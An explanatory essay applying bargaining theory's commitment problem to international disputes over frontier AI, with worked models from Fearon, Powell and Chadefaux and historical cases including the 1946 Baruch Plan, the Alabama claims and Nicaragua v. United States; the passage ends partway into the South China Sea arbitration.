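# Commitment problems in settling international disputes over frontier AI

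## Why a fair ruling may not hold when power is shifting

A commitment problem arises when a deal would leave all sides better off than conflict, but at least one side will later have reason to break it and the others know this. Political scientists use the idea mainly to explain why states go to war. It is relevant to disputes over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) because these systems may quickly make one state much stronger than its rivals. A state that has grown stronger has less reason to keep a bargain it made when it was weak. No one yet knows whether AI can shift power that fast, but a government that expects it to will already bargain differently.

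Disputes over frontier AI may concern capability, compute or control. A capability dispute is about whether a rival has crossed an agreed limit, for instance by training a system more powerful than a treaty allows. A compute dispute is about who may have the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI systems. A control dispute is about who governs a powerful system once it exists, whether one government, one company or some joint body. Capability disputes are hard to settle because one side can hide the facts, compute disputes because compute is itself a source of strength, and control disputes because control of a single system may look impossible to divide.

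An outsider can help settle a dispute by mediation, arbitration or adjudication. A mediator helps the parties find terms but cannot impose any. In arbitration, the parties appoint a tribunal for their dispute and promise beforehand to accept its decision. In adjudication, a standing court decides, with judges and procedures that were in place before the dispute began. Arbitration and adjudication both end in a third-party ruling, a decision that the parties have agreed to treat as binding. Within a country, officials can enforce a ruling by seizing the property of a party that loses and refuses to pay. Between states there is usually nobody to enforce a ruling, so it lasts only as long as the loser finds it worth obeying.

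### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory its modern form by asking why governments sometimes fail to reach a settlement that would avoid war. Wars are destructive and their outcomes uncertain, so two governments that understand this should be able to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

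Fearon gives an example in which two players must divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31 makes both better off than fighting. More generally, if one state would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives the first state a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists because war is costly, and it widens as those costs rise.

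The result assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling, and that the parties can divide the prize. It undercuts several familiar explanations of war. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements, does not by itself explain war, though writers often blame it. If fighting harms even the winner, states need a reason to fight beyond the fact that nothing prevents them. A government's expectation that it will gain more from war than it loses is not a sufficient explanation either, because it would gain even more from a settlement inside the bargaining range.

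States might fight because some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon accepted this as a logical possibility but doubted that it mattered much, since states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), rejected it even as a matter of logic. If only one state can hold some territory, state A would win it in a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of its value, then war is worth p(1 − d) to A. A lottery that awards A the territory with the same probability and destroys nothing is worth p. The other side gains in the same way, so both prefer the lottery.

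Before an impartial tribunal rules, the two sides are in much the same position as in that lottery, because each has some chance of winning and neither has to fight a war. Powell himself makes this comparison, using a contract dispute in which the parties will prefer arbitration to expensive litigation if their chances are about the same in both. But the arbitration has to be binding, because if the loser can ignore the result and go to court anyway, it "has little to offer". The same would be true of a ruling on who governs a powerful AI system. The states might well agree on a fair procedure and still have no assurance that the loser would comply with the ruling.

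### Hidden information and unreliable promises

Fearon offers two main answers to his puzzle, and they call for different remedies. The first is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. If each player in the $100 game feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both.

Governments cannot easily settle disagreements about who would win a war by talking. When a government loses nothing by making a claim, it will claim whatever wins it the best terms, so a sensible rival learns nothing from the claim. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. It could not simply tell the Russians so, because they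 would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Governments can make their claims believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can itself raise the risk of war.

The other answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when nothing is hidden. Fearon's main case is preventive war, which a declining state starts to avoid having to bargain or fight later from a weaker position. He argues that such a state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, whether or not it also fears an attack. German leaders in 1914 watched Russian military power rise and worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid being attacked while it was still comparatively weak, but Fearon judges that such a promise would have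 been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. He claims that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Powell gives commitment problems more weight because hidden information explains some conflicts badly. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters presumably knew a good deal about each other. Hidden information also poorly explains Britain's decision to fight in 1939. In the standard models, a satisfied state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to make the necessary concessions, however large, because fighting would leave it worse off. But British leaders became readier to fight as they learned more about Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Powell acknowledges that this reading depends on a judgement about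 what would have happened had both governments been fully informed.

Most real disputes involve both an information problem and a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's answers to a race for superintelligent AI and gives more weight to the commitment problem. A dispute procedure can reduce the information problem by using inspectors who can establish what a rival's system does or how many chips it runs on. A skilled mediator may also help a little, although a government has the same reasons to bluff to a mediator as to its opponent. But neither inspection nor mediation gives a state that will be stronger in five years a reason to honour today's terms.

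### How large a shift is too large

Powell turned this idea into a general condition. Two states, 1 and 2, share a benefit worth 1 in every period. Both value a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit today, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could secure by fighting at time t. State 1's relative power is going to grow, so it is called the rising state, and state 2 is the declining state.

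To keep the peace, state 1 must offer state 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of today's benefit, which is 1. Beyond that it can only make promises, and there is a limit to the promises anyone should believe. From the next period on, state 1 can always get M₁(t+1) by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and the most it can credibly leave to state 2 is B − M₁(t+1). Discounted to the present, its best credible offer is 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If that falls short of M₂(t), state 2 fights now. Because 1 + δB equals B, the terms rearrange into Powell's inequality:

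δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The bargaining surplus is the amount by which peace is worth more than war to the two states together. If power shifts towards the rising state by more than this surplus from one period to the next, no division of the benefits can keep the peace, even though there are divisions that both states would prefer to fighting.

The condition covers three causes of war that look separate. One is preventive war, in which the shift in power comes from outside the negotiation, for example from economic growth or a new weapon. If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and the states are very patient, they fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the value, Δ must exceed 25 percentage points for them to fight. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning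 cannot rise by more than 100 points.

Preemptive war arises when striking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so negotiating itself shifts power to the opponent. If striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning and being struck first subtracts f, patient states fight when 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the same threshold as before with 2f in place of Δ.

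The remaining case is bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. According to Powell, however, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) found that states do not fight so long as each small concession changes their relative power only a little. The losing side gives way step by step because at each step it would be no better off fighting.

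Fighting becomes possible when a concession causes a sudden shift in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might. How large the shift must be depends on who sets the terms. If the state demanding change also makes the offers, Powell shows that a sudden shift of any size can be enough for patient states. If its opponent makes them, the chance of victory must jump by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys. That is again 25 points if war destroys a fifth. The state that sets the terms collects most of what peace saves, so it can lose some power and still prefer peace. Chip allocations can shift power in this way to the extent that today's allocation decides who will train the strongest systems next year. A ruling on compute then also affects how well each side can bargain over the next ruling.

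Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring an attack costs money every year, and a government may come to think that one war would be cheaper than indefinite deterrence. Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of staying permanently ready for a Soviet nuclear attack. An AI agreement that required heavy, permanent vigilance could lead a government to the same conclusion.

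### A tribunal in a two-period dispute

To see what a ruling can and cannot do, suppose a good is worth 1 in each of two periods and both states value the periods equally. A war settles who holds the good from then on and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 in the second.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 of a good worth 2, minus 0.1 in war losses, for a total of 1.3. The rising state can expect 0.5. Suppose instead that they keep the peace and the rising state dictates terms once it is stronger. In period two the declining state could get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting, so the rising state need not leave it more than that. Even if the rising state gives up the entire good in period one, which is worth 1, peace is worth at most 1.2 to the declining state. The declining state therefore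 fights, because it can expect 1.3 from fighting now.

Now add a tribunal, which looks at the present balance and awards the declining state 0.7 of the good in each period.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War in period one | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace without a ruling, rising state dictating later | at most 1.2 | at least 0.8 |
| Award of 0.7 to the declining state in each period, if both comply | 1.4 | 0.6 |

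Both states prefer the award to immediate war: the declining state gets 1.4 rather than 1.3, and the rising state gets 0.6 rather than 0.5. In period two, however, the rising state gets 0.3 if it complies and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 if it fights. The award then holds only if defiance brings a penalty of at least 0.3 beyond the 0.1 lost by fighting, through consequences such as sanctions, lost trade, or the hostility of other states. If the declining state's later chance of winning is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the rising state can expect 0.8 from fighting, and the penalty must be at least 0.5. As long as the rising state would gain by defying the award without a penalty, any further drop in the declining state's chance of winning raises the penalty needed by the same amount.

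Those figures are minimums. A strong state may be able to overturn a ruling without fighting, by taking what it wants and leaving its rival to choose between going to war and accepting the loss. With the later chance at 0.3, the rising state could seize 0.8 and expect the other to accept it, which is 0.5 more than it gets by complying.

A ruling that nobody expects to last does not even delay a fight. If the declining state foresees defiance, it values the ruling at 0.7 now and 0.2 later, or 0.9 in all. That is far below the 1.3 it can get by fighting at once, so it has no reason to go to the tribunal. Whether real courts have been able to make defiance damaging to powerful states is a historical question outside the model's scope.

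The tribunal could sometimes do better with a ruling that anticipates the shift in power instead of freezing the present balance. For example, it could give the declining state the whole good in period one and 0.35 of it in period two. The declining state would get 1.35 in total and the rising state 0.65, which is better for both than war now. In period two, the rising state would lose by starting a war, because it would get 0.6 from fighting and 0.65 from complying. The award would survive as long as the rising state had to start the fight itself to undo it. But the rising state would still gain if it could seize the good and leave its rival to decide whether to go to war.

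That solution fails when the shift in power is large enough. If the declining state's chance of winning a later war is 0.1, the rising state will not accept less than 0.8 in period two unless defiance carries a penalty. The declining state can then count on at most 1 now and 0.2 later, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting now, no matter who sets the terms. Under Powell's inequality, this happens when the shift exceeds the surplus from avoiding war. The surplus here is 0.2, because the two periods are worth 2 and war now leaves 1.8. With a later chance of 0.3, the rising state's value for war goes from 0.5 to 0.6, a shift of 0.1, so war depends on the rising state dictating the terms. With a later chance of 0.1, the shift is 0.3, and only a penalty for defiance or a smaller shift in power can make the ruling hold.

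### Bargaining over power itself

Powell himself came to doubt how often shifts of this size occur. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he points out that the condition seems to require a very large change, and that states partly choose their own strength by deciding how much to spend on arms. A state that sees itself slipping can spend more, so a sudden change in resources may produce only a modest change in power.

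Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who argue that if rivals can fully observe a military build-up that takes time to pay off, they will deter it before it starts. The danger comes from secret or ambiguous build-ups. On this view, verification, the means by which parties check whether others are keeping an agreement, not only settles questions of fact but can also keep the commitment problem from arising by exposing a build-up early.

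*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) raises a more basic objection. In most models, states bargain over territory or money, but not over the shift in power itself. Real states also negotiate over weapons, troop positions and demilitarised zones. A rising state that knows its growth may provoke an attack would therefore have reason to offer to grow less.

He begins with a two-period model much like the example above, in which the rising state makes the offers. When neither side discounts the future, war follows if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles, as it does in the example, where it goes from 0.3 to 0.7. He then lets the states bargain over both territory and military resources, and proves that war never occurs, however large the shift would otherwise have been. Fearon had mentioned this possibility in 1995 without working it out.

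In the example, if the rising state scraps enough arms to hold its later chance of winning to 0.6, the declining state can count on 0.3 in period two. Peace is then worth up to 1.3 to the declining state, the same as war. If the rising state's chance is held slightly lower, the declining state strictly prefers peace. The rising state gets about 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it would get if attacked, so disarming is in its own interest. Disarming also helps the tribunal. If the rising state's later chance is no more than 0.4, fighting is worth at most 0.3 to it, and the award of 0.7 in each period needs no penalty to deter war.

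A promise about arms can be more credible than a promise about territory because it is harder to reverse. A state can break its word overnight, but it cannot quickly rebuild a battleship it has broken up. Chadefaux's leading example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none", and Japan was expanding fast. The treaty fixed battleship strength at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The United States, which had the most room to grow, thus agreed to build less than it could have. The treaty also involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

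This is decent evidence that rising powers will sometimes limit themselves, but weaker evidence that doing so prevented a war, because Britain and the United States might never have fought anyway. Chadefaux replies that people at the time took the danger seriously. He also argues that successful restraint is hard to see, since a state that expects its growth to alarm others may choose not to grow. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. The ratios did not last in any case, as Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

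Chadefaux acknowledges that the remedy can fail. Some sources of strength, such as training, morale and knowledge, are hard to hand over or destroy. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because they mostly multiply the value of material forces, which a state can limit. Power may also shift in large steps. A first nuclear weapon changes a state's position all at once, and there may be no partial concession that satisfies a rival without leaving the conceding state exposed in turn.

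The problem is harder when the source of a state's power is also the thing it wants. He suggests that China, for example, might not be willing to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. He shows that war then becomes possible again if the two states value the future differently. The worst combination is a patient declining state, which cares a great deal about its later weakness, and an impatient rising one, which will not give up much now for a later benefit.

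A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against another, and it may refuse to disarm if the second relationship matters more to it. The more neighbours it has, the more security it gives up by disarming. Domestic opposition can also obstruct a deal. In 1930 an assailant tried to assassinate Prime Minister Hamaguchi of Japan, whose government had signed the follow-up naval agreement in London. Many right-wing politicians and the army regarded that agreement as treason. Even a leader who can win domestic support for such a deal cannot guarantee that the next leader will keep it.

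Most of these difficulties apply to frontier AI. Chips and data centres, like battleships, are physical, slow to build and expensive. But a trained model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy, and researchers still know how to build a better one after a government shuts down their data centre. The same computing power serves hospitals, banks and armies, so giving it up means losing income as well as military strength. A limit agreed between two leading states would also weaken both against any third state that stayed outside it. Some future system might also give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Power would then shift in one jump, and the rivals might have no smaller step to bargain over.

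## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international control of a technology one state already had

The atomic bomb had shifted power suddenly, and in 1946 governments tried to negotiate international control of it. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs before the controls were set up. Neither side gave way, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

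The talks took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 countries that the General Assembly created in January 1946. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had each secured some protection before the commission met. As Wu recounts in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, American diplomats insisted that the commission work in stages, finishing each before starting the next. Soviet diplomats agreed mainly in exchange for tying the commission closely to the Security Council.

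### An authority to own the dangerous plants

The American proposal grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, wrote the report for a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting. The consultants did not believe inspection alone could work, because making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve most of the same steps. An inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do later.

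The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run safer reactors under licence. If anyone else operated a dangerous plant, that alone would be a warning, whatever its stated purpose.

The Authority could not have stopped a government determined to seize the plants on its soil. The consultants wanted to spread the plants across countries so that if one government seized its plants, others would still have their own. Acheson saw the plan mainly as a warning device. Once complete, the plan would have come close to a self-enforcing agreement, one that each side keeps because breaking it would leave that side worse off. A state that seized its local plants would have started an arms race from roughly the same position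 as its rivals.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The offences included possessing a bomb, separating bomb material illegally and seizing one of the Authority's plants. Baruch estimated that a state that seized a plant could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left no time for long debate, so the permanent members would have to give up their veto over punishing atomic violations.

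### Who gives up what first

Under Baruch's plan, countries would first ratify a treaty creating the Authority. One of its earliest jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, with its staff free to enter every member country, and to bring those materials under its control. It would also take over the dangerous plants. The United States would wait until the whole system, including penalties, was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of its existing ones and gave the Authority full information on how to produce them. The commission would decide when each stage was complete, according to the text Baruch submitted in December, which survives in Gromyko's *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946).

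The danger to the Soviet Union came early, because the survey would show American officials where it had its uranium and how far its scientists had got, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bomber bases. If the United States then found a reason to stop, it would have learned its rival's main secrets and given up very little. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. It had to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

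The United States would therefore have to keep its promise to disarm when it had least reason to do so. The consultants had even presented this as an advantage. They assured American readers, in the part of their report reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the plan broke down partway through. The State Department had published the report, so Soviet officials could read that assurance too.

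Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal on 19 June. States would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing stocks within three months of it taking effect. Each state would pass its own laws to punish violations. One committee would work on exchanging scientific information and another on ways to check compliance. Permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

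This order put the United States at risk. After three months it would have no bombs and perhaps no inspectors in the Soviet Union, since nobody would yet have agreed how inspection should work. It had sent much of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union still had large armies. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator, warned Acheson's committee that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. The Soviet Union could also have continued a secret bomb programme. The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, cited a precedent when he objected to a ban without inspection. *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report in Papers Past, records that he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ weapons in 1925, and that the major powers had gone on researching and stockpiling them.

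The United States would still have had its scientists and their experience, so it could have built new bombs. But a Soviet invasion of Western Europe might have been over before the bombs were ready.

In principle the two governments could have alternated small steps, so that neither ever had much to gain by walking away. The consultants left the schedule to diplomats. They wrote that the order of steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it could operate. But the two questions were connected, because the plan could not operate unless governments could safely join it.

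It was also hard to divide the plan into small steps. Once inspectors had mapped a country's uranium deposits, the country could not take that information back. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, too few for a long series of matched reductions. Even that number was secret, and revealing it would have shown Stalin how weak the American monopoly was.

### The dispute over the veto

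Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, and several critics thought he was wasting it. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to respond as they liked, even by declaring war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the veto would matter little once the system had broken down. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. This seems right about enforcement, because a Security Council vote would not have made it any easier to fight the Soviet Union.

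The veto mattered more as protection against a biased judge. The United States and its allies dominated the Security Council, and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control organisation to be American in practice. Without a veto, a hostile majority could have found the Soviet Union guilty of a violation and given legal cover to an attack. In July Gromyko denied that his government wanted to leave punishment to national courts alone. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary. But under his plan any permanent member could still block sanctions against itself.

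The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. Skobeltsyn warned in October that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Their cables show that they took the talks seriously, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In the later talks, Soviet diplomats accepted only periodic inspections of declared sites and offered little on hidden ones.

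At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote settled nothing because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947, and the talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb.

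### Why the plan failed

The talks may have failed because neither government was sincere, but that does not explain why both had decided that an honest deal was not worth pursuing. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the most the United States could offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected their country to stay ahead for decades. Historians also believe that the Soviet government never expected the United States to accept Gromyko's proposal.

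Another explanation is that Stalin was going to build a bomb whatever happened. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either, which is close to the commitment problem. But Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and does not seem to have feared an arms race, so he might have wanted a bomb even if he had believed American promises.

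Secrecy distorted the American view of how fast power was shifting. Bush and his colleague James Conant warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb just under five years later. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and controlled much of the secret information, usually predicted it would take twenty. Truman accepted his view that the monopoly would last, and a government that expects a long lead has little reason to offer much for a deal.

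The same mistake may have made war less likely. A state about to lose a monopoly has a motive for preventive war, and several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not. The public was tired of war, the government was overconfident about its lead, and military planners did not know where many of their targets were. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. This fits Powell's condition reasonably well, because the shift in power was large but so were the expected losses from a war to prevent it.

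Domestic politics also did damage by helping to make the American offer rigid. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch did not want to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. Baruch also told the public that his position on the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise on it. But even a more flexible negotiator would have had to find an order of steps that was safe for both sides.

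Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. The commitment problem explains why even sincere negotiators would have struggled. It is harder to show that this problem stopped the actual negotiators, because neither government seriously tested whether the other would accept a more balanced order.

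### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI still draw lessons from the plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes its failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty. That fits the Soviet objection to inspectors better than it fits the American refusal to disarm first. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Later events give this some support, since governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

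The sequencing problem carries over most directly to frontier AI. The leading state will not want to slow down before it can check on its rivals, and a state that is behind will not want to open its data centres to the leader's inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe note that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. The risk may be greater with AI, because an inspector with access to a model's files could copy the capability itself, which an inspector visiting a uranium mine could not do.

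Other parts of the comparison are weaker. No state has a monopoly on AI, so no single government can offer to give one up. In the 1940s governments owned and funded nuclear technology, and Truman could have ordered the bombs dismantled. Private companies now develop most frontier AI, so a government that promised restraint would have to impose it on firms that profit from the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If they are right, the leading state may remain tempted to break an agreement.

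AI also differs from atomic energy in its raw materials. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants made control of uranium and thorium the Authority's first task, on which all the others depended. AI has no close equivalent. People can copy data and methods, and the nearest substitute for uranium, the advanced chip, is a manufactured product whose supply can grow every year. But uranium was also easier to obtain than American officials had hoped. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's output, yet the Soviet Union found enough for a bomb within four years. Control of chips could fail similarly if a rival learned to make its own.

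## Court rulings against powerful states

The Baruch Plan failed before any international body could rule against a great power. Judges and arbitrators have ruled against great powers in other disputes. Britain paid what a tribunal ordered in 1872, but the United States ignored the International Court of Justice's ruling in 1986, and China rejected an arbitral award in 2016. The cases differed in their stakes and in the consequences of defiance, and only Britain was declining relative to its opponent.

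### Britain and the Alabama claims

During the American Civil War, British shipyards built several ships that the Confederacy used to raid Northern merchant shipping. One of them, the *Alabama*, reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels, as Dipublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* notes. After the war, the United States demanded compensation from Britain, arguing that a neutral country should have stopped the ships from leaving port.

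Some Americans wanted far more than the price of the lost ships. Senator Charles Sumner argued that the raiders had kept the Confederacy going after the Battle of Gettysburg, and that Britain therefore owed the United States the cost of the war from then on. According to *Alabama Claims* (1991), he proposed that Britain pay $2 billion and hand over Canada as well. No British government would have let arbitrators decide a claim of that size.

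Britain and the United States narrowed their dispute before the arbitrators ruled on it. In the Treaty of Washington of May 1871, Britain expressed regret and accepted rules on neutral conduct by which the tribunal would judge it. The tribunal was to have five arbitrators, one named by the Queen, according to the London Gazette's *Decision and Award*. The American president, the king of Italy, the president of Switzerland and the emperor of Brazil named the others. When the American lawyers raised the wider war costs anyway, Britain threatened to leave. It stayed only because the arbitrators announced in June 1872 that they would disregard those costs.

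The tribunal held Britain responsible for the *Alabama* unanimously and for two other ships, the *Florida* and the *Shenandoah*, by divided votes. The United States had asked for $24 million, and the tribunal awarded it $15.5 million in gold. The British arbitrator refused to sign, but Britain paid on time by surrendering American government bonds of the same value, as Law360 Canada's *Modern international arbitration* recounts. The award was less than 1 percent of Sumner's figure and roughly 4 percent of the British government's annual revenue.

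Power was shifting towards the United States, which already had more people than Britain and was about to overtake it economically. Britain had little to gain from waiting, because in any later quarrel it would have been weaker and Canada harder to defend. The new rules were also useful to Britain, which had the world's largest merchant fleet and would want American shipyards closed to its enemies in a future European war. Paying did Britain much less harm than refusing would have, and each year made it less likely that Britain could take the money back.

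The United States offers a harder test of compliance, because it was a rising state when it lost a fisheries dispute with Britain. In 1877 a commission at Halifax ordered it to pay Britain $5.5 million, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation Anglo american relations and the geneva tribunal*. Many in Congress thought the sum outrageous, but the United States paid it the next year. The amount was too small to affect the balance of power between the two countries.

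In the Alabama dispute, the governments removed the most dangerous part by negotiation and left the tribunal to settle liability and compensation. Campaigners for arbitration took the award as proof that tribunals could replace war, but the earlier negotiation seems to support Woodrow Wilson's more cautious view that it "ended, not a controversy but a judicial process at the end of a controversy".

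### The United States and Nicaragua

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the Central Intelligence Agency had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. In April 1984 Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states.

The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. Some consent after the dispute has arisen, as Britain and the United States did in 1871. Others consent in advance, either in a treaty or by a declaration accepting the Court's "compulsory jurisdiction", which lets any state that has made a similar declaration sue them. The United States made such a declaration in 1946. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the American government announced that the declaration no longer covered Central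 America. But the declaration required six months' notice, and the judges held the United States to it.

The judges accepted this basis for the case by 11 votes to 5, and a second basis, a 1956 friendship treaty, by 14 votes to 2. They agreed by 15 to 1 that they could hear the case, according to the International Court of Justice's summary. The United States then stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction altogether.

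The International Court of Justice can rule even if a state refuses to take part, but the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court found on 27 June 1986 that the United States had used force unlawfully, intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and interrupted peaceful shipping, and that it owed compensation.

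The Court had no means of collecting the money. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member promises to obey the Court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. If the loser does not comply, the winner can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures. Any permanent member can veto those measures, even if it lost the case. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. In 1946, Baruch had wanted to deny the protection of the veto to states that violated atomic agreements.

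In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment, which kept Nicaragua from obtaining any compensation, as *Nicaragua v. United States* notes. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras the same year. Congress ended military aid in 1988, but probably more because of the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran than because of the judgment. After the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election, Nicaragua's National Assembly passed a law meant to preserve the claim, according to Envío's *Central America*. The new government of Violeta Chamorro, which wanted good relations with Washington, withdrew the claim anyway.

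The United States was far stronger than Nicaragua throughout, so the case involved no great shift in power. It is mainly evidence about the consequences a powerful state faces for defying a court, and here they were mild. The United States received criticism and a hostile vote in the General Assembly, but no sanctions. In February 1987, less than a year after the judgment, it brought a case against Italy in the same court, and Italy appeared and argued its side.

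The Court itself may have lost more, since Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts its compulsory jurisdiction. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific.

### China and the South China Sea

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, including waters near the coasts of the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia. In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground that the Philippines also claims. In January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. By joining the convention in 1996, China had agreed in advance to arbitrate many kinds of maritime dispute, though in 2006 it opted out of some, including disputes over sea boundaries.

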